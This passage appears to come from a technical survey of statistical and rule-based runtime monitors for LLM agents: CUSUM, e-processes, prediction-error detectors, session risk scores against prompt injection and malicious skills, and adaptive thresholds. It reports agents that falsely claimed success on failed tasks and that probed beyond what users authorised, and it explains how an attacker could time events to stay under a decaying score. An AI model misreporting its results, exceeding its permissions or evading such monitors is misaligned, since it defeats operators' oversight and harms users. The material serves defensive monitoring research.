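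*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks and ended 64 of the other 71 by claiming success, so its own reports were no help in identifying failures. The monitor combined six signals into a score for each step, including the number of tokens written, phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, and how far the next screen differed from a prediction fitted to successful runs. It then fed the scores into a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5. With a 10% tolerance for false alarms, the monitor caught 42% of failures, at a median of 31 steps before the run ended. Its actual false alarm rate was 6.6%.

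Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so a monitor that adds up evidence across steps may only be measuring run length. After the runs had ended, total token count separated failures from successes almost as well as a combination of eight signals (an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance). During the runs, the CUSUM monitor caught more failures than a trigger based on token count, with 41% against 34% at a 10% tolerance and 56% against 38% at a 20% tolerance. Evaluations of similar monitors should include the same comparison, because a step counter needs almost no computation.

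### A limit that holds at every step

CUSUM with a calibrated limit needs a sample of safe runs. Another line of work derives the limit from theory. The quantity to watch is the likelihood ratio of everything seen so far. In E-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues define it as

*M* = probability of the scores so far in failing runs / probability of the same scores in successful runs

(strictly a ratio of probability densities). An alarm goes off when *M* exceeds 1/α, where α is the tolerated false alarm rate. For a 5% tolerance, the limit is 20.

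To see why this works, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at every step that the run will fail, at odds that would be fair if the run were going to succeed. *M* is the amount of money the gambler has. Suppose suspicious steps make up 10% of the steps in successful runs and 30% in failing ones. A suspicious step then multiplies *M* by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so on average the gambler neither wins nor loses money.

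Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. In successful runs, the average amount at the end is still 1, because choosing when to stop doesn't change the average in a fair game. If the gambler reached 20 in more than 5% of successful runs, those runs alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. So at most 5% of successful runs ever reach 20 and trigger an alarm. This result is called Ville's inequality. A quantity like *M* is called an e-process, meaning that its average under the "all is well" assumption never exceeds 1, whatever rule decides when the game stops.

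The argument holds however long the run is and however often the monitor checks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same type of limit and lists a retrieval, a tool call or a whole batch of runs as points for checking the alarm.

The Bayesian bar depends on the base rate and the two costs, whereas the limit 1/α depends only on the tolerated false alarm rate, α. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of trouble and a cost ratio of 0.1, the bar on the product of likelihood ratios was 9.9, which would also keep the false alarm rate to at most about 10%.

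The drawback is that alarms can come late. Even the density ratio, which grows fastest of all e-processes in failing runs (measured by the average of its logarithm), can grow slowly. In the betting example, three suspicious steps in a row raise *M* to 27 and trigger an alarm. But only 30% of the steps in a typical failing run are suspicious, so *M* takes about 20 steps or more on average to reach the threshold of 20, and many agent runs end sooner.

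### Estimating the ratio

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so E-valuator estimates *M* with its classifiers, one for each step number. Let *g* be the current classifier's estimate, from the scores so far, of the chance that the run will succeed, and let π be the share of calibration runs that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

*M* ≈ (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π).

If 80% of calibration runs succeeded and the classifier now gives this run a 50% chance of success, *M* is 1 × 4 = 4. The factor of 4 removes the base rate, so *M* reflects only the evidence from the scores.

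When the ratios are estimated, the game is no longer exactly fair, and the guarantee behind the 1/α limit fails. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a relaxed form of the limit that allows some extra alarms at the last step. Its false alarms exceeded the tolerance on four of six datasets. False alarms under the plain 1/α limit also exceeded the tolerance in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*.

The recommended version of E-valuator therefore takes its limit from data. It trains the classifiers on half of the calibration runs and sets a high-probability limit from the highest *M* in each successful run of the other half, as for a fixed threshold. For an overall tolerance of 5%, the split that Sadhuka and colleagues use requires at least 116 successful runs in the second half. If 57% of runs succeed, as in their MATH test, that means roughly 400 labelled runs in all.

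The tests used six sets of questions, two tool-using agents and one model that reasons step by step. The scores were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The calibrated version kept false alarms within the tolerance on all six sets and had the highest or joint-highest detection rate among the methods that did so. On HotpotQA, it flagged failing runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated fixed threshold. Stopping the runs it flagged on MATH reduced accuracy from 57% to 49% and saved 16% of the tokens. The raw, rescaled and fixed-threshold monitors saved less than 2% at a similar accuracy.

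Only some of these gains come from adding up evidence. On HotpotQA, E-valuator's false alarm rate was 31%, compared with 12% for the fixed threshold, so part of its lead in detection came from using more of the allowed false alarm rate. On MATH, many of its alarms came right after the first step, when there was only one step of evidence, so some of its advantage there probably comes from adjusting for the step number. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, more of the alarms came later.

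### Betting on a coding agent, and what the floor costs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, replaced the scoring model with simple rules about tool errors, repeated failed actions, and edit and test activity. They searched thousands of conditions to produce seven rules. At each step, the monitor multiplies its stake by a factor above 1 if any rule fires and below 1 if none does. It stops the run when the stake reaches 100, the limit for α = 1%. They tested the monitor on 120 software tasks with a small model that solved only 22. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved about a third of the tokens.

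About 91% of the alarms were correct, but 82% of all runs failed, so even random alarms would usually have been correct. The false alarm rate of 13.6% is far above 1%, but the guarantee adds other allowances to that 1%, including 10% for successful runs on which the rules fire unusually often. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor is also slow to raise an alarm. With its published settings, each step on which a rule fires multiplies the product by only 1.07, so the earliest possible alarm is at step 73.

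Giving the betting product CUSUM's floor keeps a long healthy start from using up the gambler's money, but it breaks the guarantee. The floor tops up the gambler's money whenever it falls below 1, and a gambler who receives free money in a fair game will eventually reach any limit. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* and measured the result. They monitored a small model token by token as it solved 100 school mathematics problems, using a score that rises with uncertainty and repetition.

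They first assumed that the average healthy score was at most 0.15, but it was 0.23, so ordinary text added to the sum and the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of solutions. After they raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy scores, the alarm became selective. In a set where 38% of the solutions were bad, about 60% of alarms were correct, and the monitor caught roughly half of the bad solutions. Its false alarm rate was around 20%, while a true e-process with the same limit would guarantee at most 5%. The floor is one cause. Another is that a percentile taken over all healthy tokens doesn't limit the average score in every situation, and scores based on recent text stay high for many tokens in a row.

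Ettifouri and colleagues point to e-detectors, which combine bets started at successive steps, as a way to restore a formal guarantee. For agent runs of limited length, it is simpler to set the limit from the highest sums in safe runs.

### Prediction error and the steps left after trouble begins

All of these methods take time to detect trouble after it starts. Dubey (2026) measured this delay in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, using 2,823 agent runs across 25 datasets, three agent frameworks, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the unsafe runs, Dubey injected the failure, for example by corrupting a tool's result or trapping the agent in a loop, so the step where it began was known.

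The monitor works like this:

1. After each step, record three groups of numbers, or channels. One describes the text of the step, one the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and one the action (its type, duration, output length and any error).
2. Predict the next step's numbers with a model fitted only to healthy runs. Dubey uses an echo-state network, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the final linear layer needs fitting. That takes 1.7 seconds.
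3. Compare the prediction with what happened. For each channel, take the largest squared error, scaled by the errors usual in healthy runs.
4. Feed each channel's prediction error into its own CUSUM.
5. Raise an alarm when the largest of the three sums exceeds a limit taken from the highest sums in healthy validation runs.

Separate sums matter because only four of the 43 numbers belong to the uncertainty channel, and averaging over all 43 would hide a change in those four. The separate sums contributed more than the choice of network. In simulated runs, a standard trained network did better than the echo-state network once Dubey gave it the same sums.

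The baseline is a memoryless detector, which measures only how far the current step lies from the distribution of healthy steps (its Mahalanobis distance). In 1,002 runs with injected failures, the monitor with memory had a larger advantage over this detector when more steps remained after the failure began.

| Steps left after onset | Advantage in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
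| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

Dubey's Gemini runs fit the pattern. The monitor caught 38% of Gemini's failures and 57% of an open model's on the same tasks, but Gemini's failures had a median of 4 steps left after onset, compared with 8 for the open model's. Among failures with a similar number of steps left, the monitor caught 53% of Gemini's and 56% of the open model's. On two datasets of short runs, the memoryless detector ranked runs better than the monitor did.

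Each detector caught failures that the other missed. Of the 1,002 failures, both caught 372, the monitor with memory caught another 273, the memoryless one caught another 57, and neither caught the remaining 300. Dubey also trained a combination of the two detectors on labelled runs. It relied mostly on memory in long runs and almost entirely on the memoryless distance in short ones. On nearly every dataset it was no better than whichever single detector suited that dataset, so it is mainly useful when an operator doesn't know in advance how long failures last.

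A series of tasks can also end before a statistical monitor has gathered enough evidence to act. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a replay of recorded tool-using agents over eight tasks each, with a monitor that withdraws an agent's permission once enough evidence of violations has built up. In one set, the monitor stopped 31 agents after an average delay of 2.7 tasks, while another 17 reached the end of their tasks without being stopped. In a second set of 50, it stopped only nine and reduced the average number of violations from 1.30 to 1.08. The paper concludes that short deployments also need limits on access and verified checks at runtime.

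### What fails to carry over

Dubey's healthy model is specific to the agent that produced the healthy runs. When Dubey fitted the monitor to runs of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama 3.1-8B with the same tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.53). After it was refitted on Llama's healthy runs, its AUROC was 0.89. The monitor therefore needs to be refitted on new healthy runs when the underlying model changes.

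Even raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, made the monitor less reliable. Of 30 high-temperature runs with no injected failures, 11 failed anyway. The monitor caught one of the three in which the agent made up a figure, and overall it ranked the failed runs no higher than the healthy ones. After it was refitted to healthy runs at the same temperature, its false alarm rate was still 36%. In seven of the 11 failures, the agent stopped without finishing. The monitor could not detect these, but a five-line check for an empty or incomplete last step caught all seven.

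Dubey then tried AFTraj-2K, another project's public collection of 1,111 healthy and 771 failed agent runs. The monitor ranked the runs fairly well (AUROC 0.75), but with the limit set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about what random alarms would catch. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that Huang and colleagues had already found the same gap between good ranking and usable early alarms.

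In AFTraj-2K, the cause seems to be that too few steps remain after trouble begins. In 61% of the failed runs, trouble began within three steps of the end, and neither monitor caught any of those failures. Only 53 failures had nine or more steps left when trouble began. The monitor with memory caught 51% of these, while the one without memory caught 17%.

On ATBench, another outside collection, the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. It caught about half of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. It did poorly on corrupted content in Dubey's own data too, because a wrong document need not change how the agent behaves. Detection of such failures rose from 28% to 59% with extra features that compare each tool result with the request. The monitor also missed goals that drifted slowly, since each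 step was close to the one predicted from the step before.

### Checks that need no threshold

Some failures can be detected without estimation. In Dubey's research tasks, the agent gathers figures with tools and reports a total, so a program can recompute the total from the tool results and check that the agent made every required call. Dubey compared these checks with the prediction-error monitor on the same runs, at the normal temperature.

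| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in 63 healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with CUSUM | 54% | 11 |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison favours the checks. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1-8B without refitting, though only ten healthy runs were available to test for false alarms.

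An alarm from such a check identifies what went wrong, such as a total that doesn't add up, and this proved useful for repair. Dubey restarted 55 failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Retrying without a hint fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, and also giving it the details of the error fixed 36%. Across all 120 runs in the experiment, telling the agent only which check had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73%.

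The checks only work if someone knows in advance what a correct run must contain, which is realistic for an expense report but not for an open-ended request to fix a bug. A more general check, which tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return, raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It flagged 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of loops, but none of the runs in which the agent's goal changed or tool errors cascaded. The prediction-error monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of the five datasets that contained them. A language model acting as judge caught all 21 abrupt goal changes in a smaller sample but only 18% of the corrupted-context cases, while the monitor caught every corrupted-context case. An operator who can run more than one layer should use exact checks first wherever the task allows them, and reserve the statistical monitor's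 false alarm allowance for failures that nobody can specify.

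## Keeping a risk score for each session

An operator with too few past runs to fit a likelihood ratio or set a CUSUM limit can still build a risk score by hand. Certain events add points, the points decay over time, and the total determines what the agent may do next. The statistical reason for adding up evidence still applies, but the weights come from judgement rather than data.

### Which events add risk

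Events that look like an attack are the obvious ones to count toward a session's risk score. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes a security layer for agents built on the OpenClaw framework. PRISM searches incoming messages, prompts and tool results for signs such as attempts to override instructions or extract credentials, and raises the score when it finds them. It runs a quick pattern check first. If a tool result looks suspicious, PRISM can send it to a separate scanner, which may use a language model to assess it further.

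When the scanner fails, PRISM adds a limited amount to the session's risk score. Adding nothing would help an attacker who can make the scanner time out, and blocking outright would stop the agent at every outage. Because a scanner failure raises the score, PRISM blocked harmless training material that quoted attack phrases. In Li's benchmark, it raised false alarms on 7 of 36 harmless cases without a working scanner and on 5 with one.

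ClawSentry, a monitor for coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, also rates what the agent is about to do. It guards mainly against malicious skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. In the high-security settings that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, used for their benchmarks, the score of a call is

(0.40 × danger + 0.25 × session risk + 0.15 × distrust) × (1 + 0.70 × injection / 3).

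Danger is the highest of the ratings for the tool, the file or system it would touch, and the command. Taking the highest instead of the sum keeps a single deletion from counting three times. Distrust reflects how much the operator trusts the agent and its workspace, and the injection score reflects signs of planted instructions. Session risk, the part that depends on history, is the larger of the ratings for recent high-risk events and bursts of activity. Ten calls to the same tool within five seconds give a rating of 2.

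A call with a danger rating of 2 and no other risk factors scores 0.80, below the high-risk threshold of 1.20. Right after a burst of ten calls, the same call scores 1.30. The burst therefore lowers the danger rating needed for "high risk" from 3 to 1.75.

Some actions do harm only when an agent repeats them many times. *RATION* gives the example of a log entry with planted instructions that make an agent restart a service over and over. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down. *RATION* therefore keeps separate counts of all tool calls, of calls that change data or contact a third party, and of tokens. Each count has its own threshold, by default the 95th percentile of harmless runs on similar tasks, so tasks that normally take many calls have higher thresholds.

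On the AgentDyn benchmark, agents made more calls and used more tokens under attack than on the same requests without an attack. Persuasive wording in the planted text also doesn't affect how calls and tokens are counted. But counting misses attacks that take a single call, which *RATION* leaves to explicit rules such as a list of permitted email recipients.

A chat without tools offers fewer events to count. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, study conversations that turn harmful even though each message looks acceptable, a failure they call Conversational Risk Accumulation. Their basic score is a weighted sum of three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

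score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance.

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's stated purpose. Disclosure measures how completely the model's answers have described a person or organisation. Sensitive details count for more, and the signal rises faster as the description nears completion. Compliance rises when the model refuses less and less often over a six-turn window. A score of 0.45 triggers a warning.

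### Whose score it is

PRISM keeps a risk score for each conversation and for each session. Suspicious incoming messages raise the conversation's score, while suspicious prompts and tool results raise the session's score. Li ties risk to conversations and sessions rather than to the channel that carries the messages, so that unrelated sessions don't share it. If ten people use one support channel, a suspicious message from one of them should not cause the other nine to lose access to tools.

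Keeping separate scores for the session and the conversation can also split up related evidence. A poisoned web page raises the session's score, but PRISM checks the conversation's score before it sends a message. As Li describes the design, such a page would not by itself cause PRISM to hold back the message, although a separate filter still checks it for credentials.

ClawSentry keeps a separate history for each session, *RATION* for each task, and Mishra and colleagues for each chat. None of the four systems keeps a score for each user. A user score would help against someone who spreads an attack over several sessions, because opening a new session would no longer reset the score. But if the attack arrives in a web page or a skill, the user is the victim, and a lasting score would restrict the wrong person. A user score makes more sense in chats where the user is the likely attacker,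 if people do not share accounts.

Delegation raises a similar problem. If sub-agents start with a fresh score, a compromised agent can avoid its accumulated score by handing its work to one. PRISM blocks the creation of sub-agents once a session's risk is high enough.

### How the score fades

PRISM gives each risk entry a time limit and periodically deletes the expired ones. ClawSentry counts high-risk events within a window, which Wang and colleagues set to 300 seconds for their benchmarks. Both rules make it easy to explain to a user why the monitor blocked something. But the cutoff is abrupt, so an event in a 300-second window counts in full after 299 seconds and not at all after 301. Clock-based limits also work better for bursts of activity than for slow work. If an agent runs a ten-minute test suite between two dangerous actions, the first has dropped out of the window before the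 second happens.

Exponential decay is more gradual. Suppose a score halves every *H* steps, and each new event adds its points to what is left. Planted instructions, a search for credentials and a look into another project's configuration each add 3 points, an upload to an unknown address adds 2, and a failed call adds 1. The monitor inserts a warning into the agent's prompt at 3 points, blocks uploads at 6, and pauses the session at 9 until a person has reviewed it. The table shows one ten-step session under three decay rules.

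| Step | What the agent does | Points | No decay | *H* = 5 steps | *H* = 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a bug report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens a web page with planted instructions | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Reads a project file | 0 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Makes a call that fails with an authentication error | 1 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Searches environment variables for tokens | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
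| 6 | Edits a project file | 0 | 7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 7 | Runs the tests | 0 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | Edits the file again | 0 | 7 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | Opens another project's configuration file | 3 | 10 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Tries to upload a file to an unknown address | 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

With a half-life of five steps, the score passes 6 at step 9, and the monitor blocks the upload at step 10. With a half-life of two steps, the score never gets above 5.0, so the agent receives a few warnings and the upload goes through. Without decay, the monitor would pause the session at step 9, before the agent could attempt the upload.

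The shorter half-life works better when the only problem is an unreliable server. Suppose every second call fails and each failure adds one point. With a half-life of two steps, the score levels off at 2.0 and the monitor does nothing. With a half-life of five steps, it levels off at about 4.1, so the agent gets warnings for the rest of the session. Without decay, the sixth failure brings the score to 6, and the monitor blocks uploads although the agent has done nothing wrong.

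In general, an event worth *w* points that recurs every *m* steps pushes the score towards a ceiling of

*w* / (1 − 2^(−*m*/*H*)).

An operator can use this formula to check that routine errors stay below the first level, but an attacker who knows the settings can also use it to keep the score below a given level. If three-point events are spaced one half-life apart, the score approaches 6 but never reaches it, whatever the half-life. Li acknowledges a similar weakness in PRISM, whose defence against gradual escalation depends on how long entries last and how the attacker times the steps.

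Some evidence should not decay. Someone who learned a stranger's workplace at turn 3 of a chat still knows it at turn 30. Mishra and colleagues therefore let disclosures accumulate, and suggest decay only as an option for very long sessions. ClawSentry keeps a record of the actions it has denied in a session, including each action's effect, such as deleting a particular credentials file, as well as the wording of the command. The monitor may therefore still recognise the attempt if the agent rephrases the command or switches to another tool. Exact repeats are simple to match, and uncertain cases go to a closer review.

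### What each level triggers

PRISM has three levels of response. At the lowest, it warns the model in the prompt not to obey instructions in fetched content. At the middle level it blocks high-risk tools, and at the highest it also blocks the creation of sub-agents. Li argues that one suspicious sign rarely justifies a refusal, but that repeated signs should gradually reduce what the agent can do.

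Warnings are easy to issue, but they may not protect much. Wang and colleagues compared three responses to a skill package that ClawSentry had flagged, using the same sample of 60 cases. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases when the monitor blocked the package, 10.5% when it gave the agent feedback while it worked, and 24.6% when it only issued a warning. They suggest that by the time a warning arrives, the attacker has already shaped the context and the model may already have read the package. PRISM's warning has the same problem whenever the planted text is already in the session.

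In ClawSentry, a higher score can also lead to a closer review. Fixed rules handle most calls, a language model reviews the unclear ones, and a second model with read-only tools investigates the few that remain unclear. Across 300 runs, the rules processed 8,310 events, of which 1,036 went to the first model and 114 to the second. A false alarm at the lower levels therefore adds some computation and a short delay, and the user may never notice it.

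In chats, a monitor can take other intermediate steps before ending the session. Mishra and colleagues recommend first asking users what they intend, then requiring confirmation or a new login, then switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists.

The rule for weighing a false alarm against a miss can help to set these levels, because how bad a false alarm is depends on the response. Suppose every response would prevent the harm. If an unnecessary review is a thousandth as bad as a miss, a review is worthwhile once the probability of trouble exceeds about 0.1%. If ending a session unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as a miss, the probability must exceed about 9%. A hand-built score isn't a probability, however, so the operator still has to find out from past sessions how often a score of, say, 6 meant trouble.

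### Who may reset it

Decay lowers a score without human input, but a legitimate task sometimes needs a higher threshold immediately. *RATION* automatically multiplies a behavioural threshold by 1.5 each time it prompts the agent to reconsider a call. After five such prompts, the threshold is about 7.6 times its original value, so a limit of 10 calls becomes about 76.

The increase lets the agent finish an unusually long task after a handful of interventions. Without it, the request to reconsider would in effect become a hard limit. But an agent that has fallen for planted instructions gets the same increase just by continuing, and nobody has to approve it. *RATION*'s explicit rules limit the damage because they do not change. For example, if the user asked for at most three emails, the limit is still three after five interventions.

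In ClawSentry, the reviewing model can raise a call's risk level freely, but it can lower the level only with a validated clearance tied to that call and its effect. Each clearance covers a single action and can't override a firm finding from the fixed rules. Only the operator's own channels can define what a session is authorized to do, so text on a web page can't extend that authority.

PRISM clears a session's score when the session ends. It can also save scores and restore them after a restart, so a crash doesn't reset them. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the monitor lift a restriction only after the risk has stayed low for some time. In the ten-step example, the monitor could block uploads at 6 points and allow them again only after five steps below 3, so an agent whose score hovers around 6 would stay restricted.

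Most operators can sensibly let minor signs fade from the score through decay and have a person review specific events before clearing them. The agent should not be able to clear its score or write to the place where the monitor stores it.

### Do hand-set weights separate safe sessions from unsafe ones?

Mishra and colleagues first illustrate their weighted sum with 30-turn conversations that use invented signal values. The harmless conversation has an average score of 0.08. In a second conversation, the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, and the score climbs to 0.51, above the warning level of 0.45. In a third, the user slowly wears down the model's refusals, and the score peaks at 0.17, too low to trigger a warning even in this invented example. These curves show how the formula behaves but are not evidence that it works on real conversations.

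The weighted sum did poorly on a test set of 240 labelled, template-generated chats, each with eight user turns. Half were attacks and half were harmless chats on matching topics. The sum's AUROC was 0.598, only a little better than chance. With the threshold set to detect 90% of attacks, the monitor raised false alarms on 67% of the harmless chats. The highest drift at any single turn did almost as well on its own, with an AUROC of 0.553.

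The weighted sum did poorly mainly on one type of attack, in which the attacker pieced together private information about someone. It usually ranked the harmless chats as riskier than these attacks (AUROC 0.159). Those harmless chats were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the disclosure signal reacted to the names and places in their biographies. The weighted sum was nearly perfect on split-up requests and on worn-down refusals (AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000).

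Disclosure has the largest weight of the three signals, yet leaving it out cut false alarms from 67% to 39%. Leaving out the compliance signal changed nothing. On a later test set with five types of attack, a search for better weights put 95% of the weight on compliance and raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78. Weights that suit one collection of attacks can be wrong for another, so operators should test published defaults on labelled sessions from the intended use before adopting them.

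Learning the combination from data helped, but less than it first seemed. A small recurrent network that used the three signals and a few others, such as reply length, reached an AUROC of 0.993 with false alarms below 1%. After a language model reworded the templates, a network trained and tested on the reworded templates reached only 0.829, with 43% false alarms. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded templates.

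Mishra and colleagues then tested the networks on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, all three user turns long. The original type of network, trained only on synthetic chats, ranked these conversations well (AUROC 0.919). But at the threshold used for the synthetic chats, it caught only 21% of the attacks, with 2% false alarms, so an operator would have to reset the threshold using real conversations. The weighted sum almost always scored attacks lower than ordinary chats (AUROC 0.063).

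GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, separated the synthetic attacks from the harmless chats without error when it read each full transcript. The text therefore contained enough evidence to tell them apart, and the hand-built signals lost much of it. Having a model read the full transcript costs more and takes longer than computing a risk score, so the score may still be useful for choosing which conversations to send to such a model.

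### Does the memory itself stop attacks?

In PRISM's benchmark, the full system blocked 42 of 44 attacks and raised false alarms on 5 of 36 harmless cases. Without the component that applies fixed rules to individual tool calls, it blocked 24. The 18 additional attacks that the full system blocked were all cases of tool misuse that those rules can catch one call at a time, without a risk score.

The scanner made a smaller difference, raising the number of blocked attacks from 20 to 24. The risk score contributed, because PRISM could block some attacks hidden in tool results only after the scanner's verdict had raised the session's risk. But the comparison varied the scanner, not risk accumulation. Li lists removing risk accumulation, which would make PRISM judge each message independently, among the most important ablations, but reports no result for it.

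Wang et al. and *RATION* come closer to isolating the effect of memory because they compare versions of a monitor with and without a particular record of earlier steps. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task under attack.

| Monitor and benchmark | Memory tested | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
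| ClawSentry, SkillsSafety | Denied actions | 19.3% → 12.7% | 29.8% → 25.5% |
| *RATION*, AgentDyn | Total limits taken from the request | 22.4% → 9.1% | 59.4% → 63.0% |
| *RATION*, AgentDyn | Behavioural thresholds | 5.9% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% |
| *RATION*, DTap (telecom) | Total limits taken from the request | 17.2% → 14.7% | 79.3% → 78.5% |
| *RATION*, DTap (telecom) | Behavioural thresholds | 6.4% → 6.4% | 77.0% → 79.2% |

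ClawSentry's percentages correspond to 7 successful attacks in 55 cases with the memory and 11 in 57 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cases. Removing the review of skill packages before first use had a larger effect, raising attack success from 12.7% to 23.7%. The test left the 300-second window and the call-frequency rules in place, so it didn't measure their value. But nobody wrote the attacks to get around this monitor, and a memory of denied actions may matter more against an attacker who expects a refusal and has prepared a second route.

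In *RATION*'s tests, the limits taken from the user's own request provided much of the protection. For a rule such as "at most three emails", the monitor needs to store only a count, and a violation is easy to interpret. The behavioural thresholds, which come from past runs, helped on AgentDyn, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. On DTap's telecom tasks, they prevented no further attacks. Their exact starting level seems to matter little, since attack success on AgentDyn stayed between 1.0% and 1.4% whether they started at the 80th percentile of harmless runs, the 95th or the maximum.

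The developers of *RATION* also tested it on ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. In 83% of runs without a defence, agents responded to a missing web page by probing other addresses or widening the search beyond what the user had authorised. This happened in no runs with *RATION*. The paper presents the result as support for cumulative control, but the tool list and the explicit rules were also active, and either could have prevented this behaviour.

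## Letting the threshold follow recent behaviour

Unlike a risk score, an adaptive baseline comes to treat a run of unusual events as normal, so a harmless change eventually stops causing alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists the retrieval system, user feedback and the refusal policy as possible sources of drift after deployment, in addition to updated models, added tools and new tasks.

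### The average plus a multiple of the spread

A common adaptive baseline keeps a running average *m* of the anomaly score and a running variance *v*. For each new score *a*, the monitor does three things:

1. It raises an alarm if *a* > *m* + *k*√*v*.
2. It moves the variance: new *v* = (1 − λ)·*v* + λ·(*a* − *m*)².
3. It moves the average: new *m* = (1 − λ)·*m* + λ·*a*.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest score, and *k* is the number of standard deviations the monitor allows. Statisticians call *m* an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA.

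Suppose the scores have averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and *k* is 3, so the threshold is 0.35. The scores then jump to 0.50 and stay there. The table shows the threshold at each step after the jump.

| Step after the jump | Threshold, λ = 0.25 | Threshold, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 (alarm) | 0.35 (alarm) |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.40 (alarm) |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.44 (alarm) |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.48 (alarm) |
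| 5 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The faster monitor raises one alarm and the slower one raises four, after which neither raises any more. Most of the rise in the threshold comes from the spread, because the jump itself counts as variation. At λ = 0.25, the threshold overshoots so far that a score of 0.85 would pass just two steps after the first alarm. If the jump came from an agent that has started following planted instructions rather than from a harmless update, the outcome depends on how the operator or the monitor responds to that first alarm.

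Some monitors include the new score in the average and spread before comparing it with them, which makes the deviation look smaller. With a plain window of the last ten scores, including the current one, no score can be more than three standard deviations above the average, however extreme it is, so a three-standard-deviation limit would never trigger an alarm.

### AMDM, a moving average for agents

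*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) applies this idea to agents in a method called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). AMDM tracks about 15 metrics, such as latency, cost, toxic outputs and user feedback. It rescales each metric by its own recent average and spread, then combines the metrics into five scores for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact. Each score has a moving-average threshold with λ = 0.25. A second test raises an alarm when the combination of all five scores is unusual, for example when efficiency jumps while safety falls. This test uses the Mahalanobis distance, as the memoryless detector in Dubey's tests did.

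Compared with static thresholds, AMDM cut the false alarm rate from 4.5% to 0.9% and the detection delay from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds. These figures are averages over ten simulated runs and cover one kind of problem, agents drifting from their specification.

| Method | Detection delay | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Combined test only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
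| AMDM (both) | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

The static thresholds are a weak point of the comparison. The paper describes them only as fixed limits on each metric and does not explain how it chose them, so they may have been poorly chosen. There were also many of them. If 15 independent metrics each had a limit of three standard deviations on either side, about 4% of harmless events would cross at least one limit. That is close to the 4.5% in the table, and it would result from the number of limits rather than from their being fixed.

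A comparison at equal detection rates is fairer. When every method catches 95% of the anomalies, the false alarm rate is 18.6% for static thresholds, 12.2% for moving averages, 10.4% for the combined test and 7.5% for AMDM. AMDM's advantage over static thresholds shrinks from a factor of five to 2.5. The combined test alone does slightly better than the moving averages alone, so a good part of the gain probably comes from looking at the metrics together, which a fixed monitor could also do.

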